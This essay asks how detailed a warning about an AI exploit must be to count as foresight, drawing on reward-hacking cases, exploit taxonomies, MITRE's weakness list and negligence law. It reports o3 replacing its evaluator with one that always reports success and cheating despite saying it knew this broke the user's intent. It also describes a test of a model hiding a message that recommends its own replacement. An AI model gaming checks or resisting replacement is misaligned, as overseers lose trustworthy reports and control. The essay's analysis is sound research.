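# How Specific Must a Prediction of an AI Exploit Be to Count as Foresight?

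## Exploits, proxies and guesses about a learned goal

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behavior by which an AI system scores well on the measure its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. Warnings about it tend to be general, such as "The agent may exploit simulator bugs" (a simulator is the program that stands in for the physical world while a system trains), but the exploits that occur are always specific. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a simulator bug in which a simulated robot that was supposed to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. A designer who had written down the general warning would have been right, but could still have been completely surprised by the sliding.

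How much of the detail must a designer have named beforehand for the behavior to count as foreseen? The threshold must lie somewhere between the general warning that "the score may rise without the task being done" and a specific prediction of the hooked legs. Simulator bugs are also a standard entry on lists of risks, but does listing them help anyone form or test a hypothesis about the goal a given trained system has learned?

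### Reward, proxy, exploit

Most of the classic cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and changes over many attempts so that its total reward rises. Designers can seldom reward exactly what they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, gives two reasons. The real objective may happen so rarely that the agent never gets a reward to learn from, as with winning the dungeon game NetHack, or it may be hard to state exactly, as with a suitably polite tone. Designers therefore reward a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. The usual proxy for winning NetHack is the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

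In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define specification gaming as taking an action that the developers or users did not intend but that the evaluation function scores highly. They note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploitation during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function, including after training. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) use the broader sense in *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for detecting reward hacking.

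Neither condition depends on what anybody expected. A designer could predict every movement of an exploit and leave the loophole open, and the result would still be specification gaming. An exploit can therefore be unintended without being unforeseen, even if most of the famous anecdotes involve both.

The first condition is also less clear-cut than it looks. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and received reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead, which nobody wanted. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, was also unplanned, but it astonished experts and people were delighted with it. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it.

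An exploit is one way of gaming a proxy or the environment around it. Dharna and colleagues sort exploits by where the flaw lies. In some, the score rewards the wrong thing, so the designer has to change what the agent is rewarded for. In others, the score is reasonable but the environment has a glitch or a missing constraint that the designer has to fix. They call the boundary between the two kinds fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task.

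The best-known examples come from old video games, but recent language models also game their specifications. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested such models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. Every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

### CoastRunners

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, human players aim to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. Finishing the race was the intended goal, and the score was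 the proxy.

The trained agent steered the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. The agent did not need to finish the course to score well. Its average score was about 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than anyone can reach by completing the course normally.

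A boat that follows the route passes each target and leaves it behind, so it can earn only a limited number of points in a finished race. If it circles targets that reappear, it can earn points for as long as it keeps circling. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to the goal, and explain that such rewards can change which strategy is best. The layout matters as much as the rewards do. Dharna and colleagues judge that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been placed a little differently or the lagoon had been absent. They don't report any experiment that tested this, but it is a sensible guess, and it implies that a designer who studied the scoring rule without studying the map would have missed much of what produced the exploit.

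Clark and Amodei listed research directions but reported no fix to the game. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the course. People could also rate the agent's attempts, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei saw a problem with this last proposal, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road brings only a small penalty might treat it as equally minor in a setting where it is serious.

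### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents against each other in a physics simulator at OpenAI. Hiders had to stay out of the seekers' line of sight, and seekers had to keep hiders in view. The arena held boxes and ramps that agents could grab, drag and lock in place. Each episode ran for 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of the episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

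The researchers wanted competition alone to bring out skilled use of objects. Their proxy was a reward based on visibility, with no reward for touching a box. Every hider received +1 when all hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the signs were reversed for seekers.

For a long stretch, training went much as the researchers hoped. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were dragging ramps to the shelters and climbing in, and 10 million after that, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Three further behaviors made the experiment famous among people who collect exploits.

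The first appeared because early versions of the arena had no boundary. Hiders picked up a large object, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away across the endless plane. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. But according to OpenAI's own caption, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced in 2019, hiders with no penalty for leaving the play area learned to run endlessly with a box "in rare cases". The designers introduced a penalty of −10 for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square, and according to Dharna and colleagues they also put up walls. The fix changed both the reward and the environment, so Dharna and colleagues remark that they could have filed the case under either heading.

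Box surfing appeared after about 380 million episodes. With the ramps locked at the edge, a seeker would bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This was possible because the simulation let agents apply a movement force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground, and grabbing an object bound the agent to it. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab the box and move itself and the box together.

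Before the experiment, Baker and colleagues had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. They had believed that locking away the ramps would be the last stage, and they wrote that the new strategies surprised them. They kept surfing in the results as the fifth of six stages. By about 458 million episodes, in Quanta's count, the opposing hiders were countering it by locking every box before they built their shelter.

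Hiders also found a way to remove ramps from the arena altogether, which left the seekers with nothing to climb. A hider could push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle and force it through the wall, because the simulator handled contact between solid objects imperfectly. Baker and colleagues describe no specific repair for this in the main arena. In a simpler variant with fixed inner walls, they gave both teams a negative reward for taking an object outside the environment, but they do not present this rule as a response to the ramp exploit. They counted surfing, running away and abuse of the simulated physics as unwanted behaviors, and left methods for building environments without them to future research.

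The reward in this case was close to the point of the game, because a hider that runs forever behind a box really is hidden. The designers had not specified that hiding should take place in the arena, on the floor, with objects that stay where solid objects would. Krakovna and colleagues remark that such assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer.

### A coding model that changed the check

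The third case comes from a language model. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a range of programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the results. In one task, which used programming contest problems, the intended goal was working solutions and the measure was an automatic evaluator's score. o3 submitted a trivial program and replaced the evaluator with one that always reports success.

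Quan and colleagues would class this as "reward tampering", their term for direct changes to the mechanism that computes the score. Their list also puts modified tests under "evaluation gaming" and patched test runners under "environment exploitation", so a designer working from such a list might have anticipated this exploit under any of the three names.

o3 had finished training before METR tested it, so METR's score was not a reward and did not change the model. METR infers from the behavior that o3 was presumably rewarded in training for passing similar automatic checks, learned that cheating could earn that reward, and carried the habit into METR's tests. This is plausible, but METR did not observe the training. If so, the proxy in the strict sense was whatever checks OpenAI used in training, which METR's evaluator only closely resembled.

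The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs across one large suite, and eventually found it in every run of one task outside that suite. These figures are for an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version. On the tasks with far more hacking, the model could read the entire scoring function, which METR suspects was part of the reason.

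METR looked for successful hacks and excluded them from the capability results it reports. It did not describe a way to fix the model. It suggested that developers fix the hole in the scoring code whenever a monitor catches an exploit, because punishing the model for what the monitor catches might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### What was the boat after?

A goal hypothesis is a claim about what a trained system is disposed to bring about. People use it to explain what the system has done and to predict what it will do. It need not attribute wishes or plans to the system, but it must go beyond the behavior already seen, which is difficult because a single behavior usually fits several goals.

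One hypothesis about the boat in the lagoon is that training left the agent disposed to raise the score by whatever route the game offers. Another is that the agent is disposed to knock over targets, however many points they give. A third is that it has hardly any goal and repeats a certain sequence of turns in water that looks like this lagoon. All three predict the circling, the fires and the high score, and their predictions differ only if someone changes the game. If the designer moved the three targets to open water, an agent disposed to hit targets would follow them, while one that had only learned the sequence of turns would keep circling in the empty lagoon. If the targets stayed but the finish line gave points instead of them, and the screen showed the change, only the first hypothesis would predict that the boat starts to race. Clark and Amodei reported no such variations, so their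 account doesn't settle which of the three hypotheses is right.

There are more possible explanations for o3's exploits, because a language model can describe what its users want. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for and so could not have known that it was cheating. o3 might have misread its instructions. It might have treated the test as a puzzle in which unconventional solutions are fair, a possibility METR raises. Or training might have left it disposed to get passing marks even against instructions it understands.

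METR gathered some evidence, though on tasks other than the contest problems. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on a task about fast code, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and most runs still contained a plan to cheat. These results weigh against simple misunderstanding on those tasks, but on some others o3 reliably answered that its actions matched what the user intended. The puzzle reading is harder to rule out. When the prompt presented the work as help for scientists, with real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts, but METR admits that the scenario probably looked contrived to the model.

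A more deliberate approach is to start from the goal hypothesis and build a situation in which it predicts something unusual. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with a model acting as an email assistant, which marks each message for the user to read or ignore. In one message, a colleague recommends a better assistant. One version of the message is about the user's email assistant, which is the model itself, and the other is about an assistant for the chat program Slack. A model that "cares about being rated highly" should mark the first version to be ignored more often than the second, and the researchers use the difference between the two rates as their measure of gaming. The comparison rules out some other explanations, such as a general habit of ignoring product recommendations, but not all of them. A model disposed to avoid replacement but indifferent to ratings would produce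 the same difference.

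## Four levels of detail in describing an exploit

Before the CoastRunners agent began training, a designer could have warned only that the score could rise without the boat finishing the race. A more detailed warning could have named the lagoon and the three targets. We can divide the range between these two warnings into four levels of detail.

The broadest level is a general warning that the score may rise without the system doing the task. The second level, the exploit category, specifies a kind of weakness, such as simulator bugs or tampering with the grader. The third is the mechanism, the feature that makes the exploit possible, and the fourth is the specific behavior, what the system does. The table shows all four levels for the boat, box surfing in hide-and-seek, and o3's replacement of its evaluator.

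| Level | CoastRunners | Hide-and-seek | o3 on contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | The score may rise without the boat finishing the race | The seekers may win without playing the game the designers had in mind | The score may rise without a working solution |
| Exploit category | Points for steps along the way pay better than finishing | Simulator bug | Tampering with the grader |
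| Mechanism | Targets reappear after the boat hits them | Agents can push themselves along while off the ground, and can grab the box they stand on | The model can replace the program that scores it |
| Specific behavior | The boat circles in one lagoon and times each pass to hit three reappearing targets | A seeker climbs a locked ramp, steps onto a box and rides it to the hiders' shelter | The model submits a trivial program and swaps in an evaluator that always reports success |

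The general warning is nearly the same in every column, and anyone could write it without having seen the game. The categories take a little more knowledge, but a designer could still copy them from one project's list to the next. The mechanism is the first level that requires the designer to know something about the particular game, simulator or test.

A description can also fall between two of the four levels. "Targets reappear" is less specific than "three reappearing targets lie close enough together for a boat to circle them", which is less specific than a prediction that the boat will circle them. The four levels are a convenience, and a dispute about a particular warning may depend on a level between them.

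### Descriptions as sets

Each added level of detail narrows the set of behaviors that a description covers. The general warning about the boat covers every way of scoring well without finishing. The category covers only the ways that rely on points for intermediate steps. The mechanism covers only those that rely on targets reappearing, whether in the lagoon or anywhere else on the course. The specific behavior covers only the circling.

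All four descriptions were therefore true when the boat began to circle, so we can't tell a designer who knew about the lagoon from one who knew only that scores can mislead by asking whether their warnings came true. A narrower description can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it, so the designer who names the lagoon takes a greater risk of being wrong.

Refinement splits a category already on a designer's list of possible exploits into specific mechanisms. It doesn't add anything outside the existing categories, so if the list has no entry for tampering with the grader, splitting "simulator bugs" into forty kinds will not put o3's exploit on it.

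### Measuring specificity in bits

Bits are the usual measure of how much a description narrows down the possibilities. If N behaviors are possible and a description leaves n of them, it provides −log₂(n/N) bits. Each halving of the possibilities adds one bit, and a description that rules nothing out provides none.

In a hypothetical game, 4,096 different behaviors would score higher than the intended one. The general warning covers all of them, so it provides 0 bits of information. If naming the right category leaves 1,024 behaviors, or a quarter of them, it provides 2 bits. If naming the right mechanism leaves 32, or one in 128, it provides 7 bits. Naming the behavior itself leaves one and provides 12 bits. A designer who had named only the category would therefore have been 10 bits short of identifying the behavior.

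These numbers depend on how someone counts behaviors. One person might treat clockwise and counterclockwise circling, or wide and tight circles, as the same behavior, while another treats them as different. Suppose a second person distinguishes 64 versions of each of the 32 behaviors under the mechanism and counts everything else as before. The 32 become 2,048, and the total rises to 6,112.

| Description | Behaviors left, first count | Bits | Behaviors left, second count | Bits |
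|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 4,096 | 0 | 6,112 | 0 |
| Category | 1,024 | 2 | 3,040 | 1.0 |
| Mechanism | 32 | 7 | 2,048 | 1.6 |
| Specific behavior | 1 | 12 | 64 | 6.6 |

The mechanism has dropped from 7 bits to fewer than 2, although the game and the wording of the warnings haven't changed. Recounting can't reverse the order of the levels, because a set can't have fewer members than a set inside it. But it can change the distances between them, so a rule such as "a warning counts as foresight from 5 bits upward" would mean nothing until people had agreed on a way of counting.

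Counting also wrongly treats every behavior as equally likely, when training finds some exploits far more easily than others. A designer can fix this by replacing the share of behaviors with a probability. If she thought beforehand that the exploit had an even chance of falling in a certain category, naming that category gains her 1 bit, however many behaviors it contains. The number of bits then depends on whose probabilities are used. Under either version, bits measure only how much a description rules out, not whether it is correct. A prediction that the boat would trace figure eights around the starting line would have been wrong despite being very specific.

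### Categories that do not nest

In the invented game, every mechanism belongs to exactly one category, but real categories are less clearly separated. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments and admit that the boundary is fuzzy. They describe a case from the strategy game StarCraft II whose classification depends on what the designers did afterwards.

Researchers were training agents to command small groups of soldiers in battle. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going as planned. But when they looked at the behavior, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently. The researchers changed the boundary to stop the built-in AI from taking over, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case under flawed environments.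 They add that if the researchers had penalized the agents for handing over control, the case would have belonged under flawed rewards.

A designer making a prediction before training can't know which repair somebody will choose later. Under this classification, though, that choice determines whether her warning of "a flaw in the reward" was right about StarCraft.

The boat example has the same problem. Its mechanism depends on the environment making targets reappear and on the reward giving points for hitting them again. A designer could have stopped the exploit by removing either one. The mechanism therefore falls partly in both categories, and the descriptions form nested sets only if someone first assigns it to one. When categories overlap, we can still measure how many bits each description adds to the general warning, but more than one path leads from that warning to the behavior.

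### Descriptions chosen afterwards

If people can choose the description after seeing a behavior, they can always find an earlier one that fits. For example, Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but the hide-and-seek team, whom they quote, attribute it to the way the agents' movement worked. Someone who had warned of "simulator bugs" could claim to have predicted it, but so could someone who had warned of "unrealistic movement" or "misuse of tools", with about as much justification. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a harm was foreseeable.

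Suppose the 4,096 behaviors in the invented game divide evenly into four categories, and the designer's list contains all four. The list rules out no behaviors, so it provides 0 bits of information. One entry will still fit whatever the agent does, and the designer can point to it afterward and claim the 2 bits needed to pick one entry out of four, but those bits came from observing what the agent did.

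A list that leaves things out can gain more bits. For example, a list of 16 mechanisms that cover 32 behaviors each, without overlap, covers 512 behaviors. That is an eighth of the total, so the list gains 3 bits. This is more than the complete list of categories gained, but much less than the 7 bits its author might claim after finding the one entry that fits.

The scoring procedure in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator can become too lenient about descriptions. The paper tested how well language models notice reward hacking in 517 transcripts of coding work, 249 of which contained none. The model under test described any hacking in its own words, without seeing the researchers' list of exploit types. A second model, whose instructions included "Be generous in matching", was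 then given the description and the correct labels, and decided which labels the description matched.

This is reasonable for testing whether a model noticed the hacking, since the model doesn't need to know the official terms. But it would be far too lenient for scoring predictions. The judge sees only the correct labels, so its answer doesn't show when a vague description would also have fitted a dozen wrong ones. In a stricter procedure, someone who doesn't know the outcome would sort each prediction into the categories before anyone compares it with what the system did.

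### Where the taxonomies of 2026 cut

A published list of exploit types should help, because it fixes the descriptions before the next exploit occurs. Several such lists appeared in 2026. Most are divided mainly into exploit categories, but they define those categories by different criteria.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits into four levels by what the system takes advantage of. At the feature level, a model exploits surface traits that tend to go with high scores, such as length or agreement with the user. At the representation level, it takes a shortcut that the evaluator can't tell from honest work, such as giving a right answer with invented reasoning. At the evaluator level, it manipulates the judge, and at the environment level, it interferes with the tests, tools and logs around the task. The survey presents these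 levels as escalating as models become more capable.

Quan and colleagues use six categories in RH-Detect: output style gaming, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. They warn against reading this order as a scale of severity. They arrived at the categories by surveying the behaviors in existing datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues derived theirs from a theory about how rewards compress human goals into simple scores.

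The two lists use the word "environment" differently. Wang and colleagues put both rewriting tests and tampering with the reward at the environment level. Quan and colleagues divide the same kinds of exploit among evaluation gaming, environment exploitation and reward tampering, and put altered time limits under environment exploitation. Deshpande and colleagues instead count longer time limits as a form of test modification. If a designer had warned that o3 "may exploit its environment", the warning would cover the replaced evaluator under the survey's definitions, but not under RH-Detect's, which count that as reward tampering.

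Categories also overlap within a single list. Wang and colleagues classify sycophancy as a feature-level exploit but call a deeper form of it "representation-level". About 39 percent of the instances that Deshpande and colleagues collected contain more than one type of hack, and the categories in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of exploits, are explicitly not mutually exclusive.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses fixed rules for exploits that fit more than one category. A program checks each run's log against six categories, records every match, and picks a primary category by a set order of precedence. In one run, a model had to train and evaluate a classifier in five steps. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up results. Thaman records this as sequence manipulation,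 which means faking earlier steps to reach the end. But his proxy gaming category, which covers output that passes a shallow check while leaving out the content, seems to fit equally well.

A rule of precedence at least prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering label afterward. When Thaman checked the program's results by hand, he agreed with them on 47 of 50 flagged runs and found no missed exploits in 50 others. He concedes that the rules may miss new strategies from future models.

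Some of these lists are much more detailed. Deshpande and colleagues divide their 10 categories into 54 subcategories, and *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making the models that score answers more robust, includes types as narrow as padding a legal answer with Latin maxims that add no substance. But even a narrow type may not identify a mechanism. "Test deletion", one of the 54, describes fairly precisely what a model does, but a designer can't learn from it whether her own setup lets the model delete tests. The Latin maxims type likewise describes a bad answer without showing which feature of the scorer leads it to reward that answer. A few of the 54 do identify a feature to check, such as a programming language that treats the text "5" and the number 5 as equal. Most are finer descriptions of behavior, so a designer could go through the whole list without examining the weaknesses in her own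 system.

### How software security sets the level

Software security has a longer list of this kind, with official rules about how abstract an entry may be. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community-developed list of more than 900 weaknesses in software and hardware. A weakness is a condition, such as a missing password check, that could contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular product. Analysts use the list to record the root cause of each vulnerability they find.

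MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has four levels: pillar, class, base and variant. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* defines a pillar as a weakness that cannot be made more abstract. It distinguishes the other levels by how many of five things an entry typically specifies: behavior, property, technology, language and resource. A class specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. This scale is cruder than a measure in bits, but it doesn't require counting possible behaviors.

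Some of these levels are too abstract for a real vulnerability. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* (2024) tells analysts to use a base or variant whenever possible, or a class if no accurate base or variant exists. It does not include pillars among its recommended levels, and *CWE Relationships*, an independent guide, warns against using them. Analysts must also never assign a vulnerability to a category, which is MITRE's term for a group of weaknesses with something in common. Every entry is labelled to show whether its use is allowed, discouraged or prohibited. Improper input validation, for instance, is discouraged because people often use it in reports that contain little information when a more specific entry would fit.

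A base weakness is preferable because, by MITRE's definition, it has enough detail "to provide specific methods for detection and prevention". In the table of the three cases, the mechanism row is the first to meet this standard. A designer who reads "targets reappear after the boat hits them" knows what to look for and what to change. From "simulator bug", she would learn where to look but not what might be wrong there, so that description is more like one of MITRE's groupings than like a class.

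MITRE also separates a weakness from its impact. It notes that reports often describe what an attacker gained, such as the ability to run commands, and leave out the flaw that allowed it. A general warning that "the score may rise without the task being done" likewise describes a result without giving its cause.

The comparison is limited because MITRE's rules are for classifying vulnerabilities that someone has already found, so they don't directly determine what counts as a good prediction. The levels also don't form a neat tree. MITRE points out that many entries have several parents. The entry for hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into a program, falls under three pillars.

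Even so, the rules limit how freely an analyst can choose a description afterwards. The entries exist before the analyst sees the case, notes on each entry restrict its use, and MITRE advises checking the choice with a colleague who has somewhat different skills. If an analyst searches the list and finds no suitable entry, MITRE treats this as a possible gap and invites a proposal for a new one. Analysts can find such gaps only because they are not allowed to fall back on the broadest entries. If the list accepted "the score may rise without the task being done" as an answer, every case of specification gaming would fit that entry.

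## When a general warning counts as having foreseen the behavior

MITRE's rules set a minimum level of detail for describing a weakness that somebody has already found, while a rule for predictions has to set a minimum for warnings given beforehand. Under one candidate, the exact-behavior standard, a designer foresaw an exploit only if she named what the system went on to do. Under the kind-of-harm standard, she only had to name the right type of harm. Under the remedy standard, her description had to be detailed enough to identify a precaution that would have prevented the behavior.

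Suppose a designer had warned only of simulator bugs before the seekers began to surf on boxes. She probably foresaw the surfing under the kind-of-harm standard, but not under the exact-behavior or remedy standards. Her warning fails the remedy standard because she couldn't have worked out from it what to change.

### Naming the act

The exact-behavior standard leaves little room for hindsight. If a designer wrote before training that the boat would circle the lagoon and hit three targets as they reappeared, her prediction would clearly match the behavior, and she couldn't have copied it from a general list of risks. The standard also fits the ordinary meaning of surprise, since someone who expected some kind of simulator bug could still be astonished to see a seeker ride past on a box.

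Suppose two designers study CoastRunners before an agent is trained on it. The first notices that targets reappear, predicts that the boat will shuttle back and forth near the starting line, and proposes that each target give points only once. The second has a hunch that the boat will circle in the lagoon, but she can't say why and proposes nothing. If foresight requires naming the exact act, only the second designer foresaw the exploit. Yet the first designer's change would have removed the incentive to keep circling.

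The word "exact" is also a problem. If a designer predicted that the boat would circle counterclockwise and it circled clockwise, nobody would say the exploit had surprised her. So some differences don't count, and to decide which ones, we have to return to the original question of how general a description can be.

### Naming the kind of harm

No designer can list every path a boat might take, and people don't usually expect such detailed foresight of one another. We blame a driver who speeds past a school for endangering children, even if he could not have said which child would step into the road. The kind-of-harm standard treats designers the same way. It is difficult to apply because every event belongs to many kinds. British judges have argued about this problem for decades in negligence law, which makes careless people pay for the harm they cause.

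Before 1961, the leading English case was Polemis, from 1921. Stevedores had let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Some damage from a falling board was foreseeable, but nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark. The court made the ship's charterers pay for the whole loss because the fire was a direct result of the stevedores' carelessness.

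The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as The Wagon Mound after a ship that had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Molten metal fell from a wharf and set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil. The burning waste ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that furnace oil could burn on water.

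The oil had also congealed on the dock's slipways and interfered with work there. This damage was foreseeable, though it was slight and the dock's owners claimed nothing for it. If the judges had described the harm as damage to the dock from spilled oil, the defendants would have had to pay for the fire. The Privy Council described the harm as damage by fire, decided that a reasonable person would not have foreseen damage of that kind, and dismissed the claim in negligence.

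The judges argued for the narrower description by imagining two neighbors whose property burns in an unforeseeable fire. One of them also suffers trivial damage that was foreseeable. If that damage entitled him to compensation for everything, he could recover the cost of the fire and his neighbor could not, although both had suffered the same fire loss from the same careless act.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords chose a broader description. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had opened a manhole, covered it with a tent, set paraffin warning lamps around it and left for a tea break. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took one of the lamps inside to explore. The lamp fell down the hole and broke, and its flame ignited paraffin vapor from the spill. Flames shot up about 30 feet, and the younger boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

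The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Guest reasoned that paraffin can burn someone as a liquid or as a vapor, and that both are burning accidents, so the explosion was an "immaterial event". Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". Lord Pearce warned that too much precision would be unfair to the injured person, since "the facets of misadventure are innumerable".

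Lord Pearce also sat in the Court of Appeal's *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963, reported 1964), and this time he chose the narrow description. A factory heated metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. A workman knocked a loose asbestos-cement cover into one of the baths. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned people nearby, including a worker who had come to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that above 500 degrees the cover's material releases water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

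The worker's lawyer relied on the Hughes case, arguing that burns from hot liquid were foreseeable because everyone knew that an object falling into the bath might splash someone, and that the worker had suffered such burns. All three judges rejected the argument. Lord Pearce found it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of a splash, because a chemical change below the surface had caused the eruption.

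In Hughes, however, Lord Pearce had called the paraffin explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable", though nobody had expected the process that caused it either. He distinguished the cases on the ground that the lamp was a known source of danger, whereas nobody had suspected the cover. But this depends on treating the cover as the source of danger rather than the liquid, which everyone in the factory knew was dangerous.

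In the last of the four cases, the defendant had issued a general warning. Someone had abandoned a boat beside a block of flats owned by the council of Sutton, in London. According to Quimbee's *Jolley v. Sutton London Borough Council*, the council put a sticker on the boat in December 1988 to warn people that it was dangerous and that they should not touch it. The council also wrote that it would remove the boat within seven days, but it never did. The Law Gazette's *Tort* recounts that two boys aged 13 and 14 later propped the boat up with a car jack and some wood to repair it. It fell on the older boy and caused serious spinal injuries.

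The Court of Appeal ruled for the council, even though the council had been negligent in leaving the boat there (O'Hanlon, 1998, *Law report*). The House of Lords reversed that decision in 2000. According to the case summary *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, the judges held that children are ingenious at mischief, so the council could be liable for mischief that went beyond what was foreseeable but was of the same type.

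In all four cases, a broader and a narrower description were both true of the accident.

| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Description the final court used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wagon Mound | Damage to the dock from spilled oil | Damage to the dock by fire | Narrow | Not liable in negligence |
| Hughes | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Burns from an explosion of paraffin vapor | Broad | Liable |
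| Doughty | Burns from hot liquid thrown out of the bath | Burns from an eruption due to a chemical change | Narrow | Not liable |
| Jolley | Injury to children getting up to mischief with an abandoned boat | Injury to boys who jack up a boat to repair it | Broad | Liable |

### Morris's objection

The defendant was liable if the court described the harm broadly, and otherwise escaped liability. The American legal scholar Clarence Morris objected to the foreseeability test for this reason. If the choice of description decides the case, a judge who calls the harm foreseeable is only reporting which description she chose, and the test did not help her choose it.

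English lawyers have been almost as frank about the role of policy. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions* tells law students that the answer depends on whether the "kind of damage" is described widely or narrowly, and that the choice may be driven by a wish to expand or restrict liability. Merrills, in *Policy and Remoteness*, finds it hard to imagine a clearer example of a policy decision than The Wagon Mound. The judges in that case hoped to simplify the law and avoid injustice, but according to *Remoteness of damage in negligence*, a comment on the Court of Appeal's ruling in Jolley, lawyers have long recognized that the hope of simplifying the law "failed dismally".

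Summaries of Jolley agree that the council lost, but disagree about whether the House of Lords found the type of accident reasonably foreseeable, the question that supposedly decided the case. The summary quoted above says it was. ScotWays' *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, from a Scottish organization concerned with rights of way, says it was not, and attributes the result to the council's admission that it should have removed the boat anyway because children might fall through the rotten deck.

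One reply to Morris is that courts can take the description from their earlier finding that the defendant was careless. To make that finding, a court has to identify the risk that made the conduct careless, and it can then ask whether the harm came from that risk. Lord Justice Diplock reasoned this way in Doughty. He said the cover could splash people within about a foot of the bath if it fell hard enough, or cause an eruption that reached much further if it sank. Only the risk of splashing was known, so the factory's duty was to avoid splashing people, and no splash had touched the worker. The same method supports the result in Hughes, where leaving lamps unattended was careless because a child might get burned, and a child did get burned.

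The reply works well where everyone agrees on what made the conduct careless. It helps less with the boat in Sutton. If leaving the boat there was careless because the deck might give way, the accident with the jack fell outside that risk. But the accident was just what one should have feared if the carelessness lay in leaving a boat where children would play with it in ways nobody can list. The dispute has moved from how to describe the harm to how to describe the risk. The reply still helps somewhat, because the court has to justify its answer from what people could know before the accident instead of working backward from the injury.

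### What carries over to designers

Designers could borrow this method by writing down, before training starts, why each part of a reward worries them. But the legal standard doesn't transfer easily, because "kind of harm" in these cases means a type of result, such as a burn. For CoastRunners, the corresponding result is a rising score in an unfinished race, and predicting that is only giving the general warning. Dharna and colleagues remark that most experienced AI developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. If naming the harm were enough, these developers would count as having foreseen nearly every exploit.

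This is the hardest counterexample for the kind-of-harm standard. Requiring the designer to name an exploit category instead, such as simulator bugs, could avoid it. But Morris's objection then applies again, because categories can be broad or narrow and a reviewer can choose among them after seeing the behavior.

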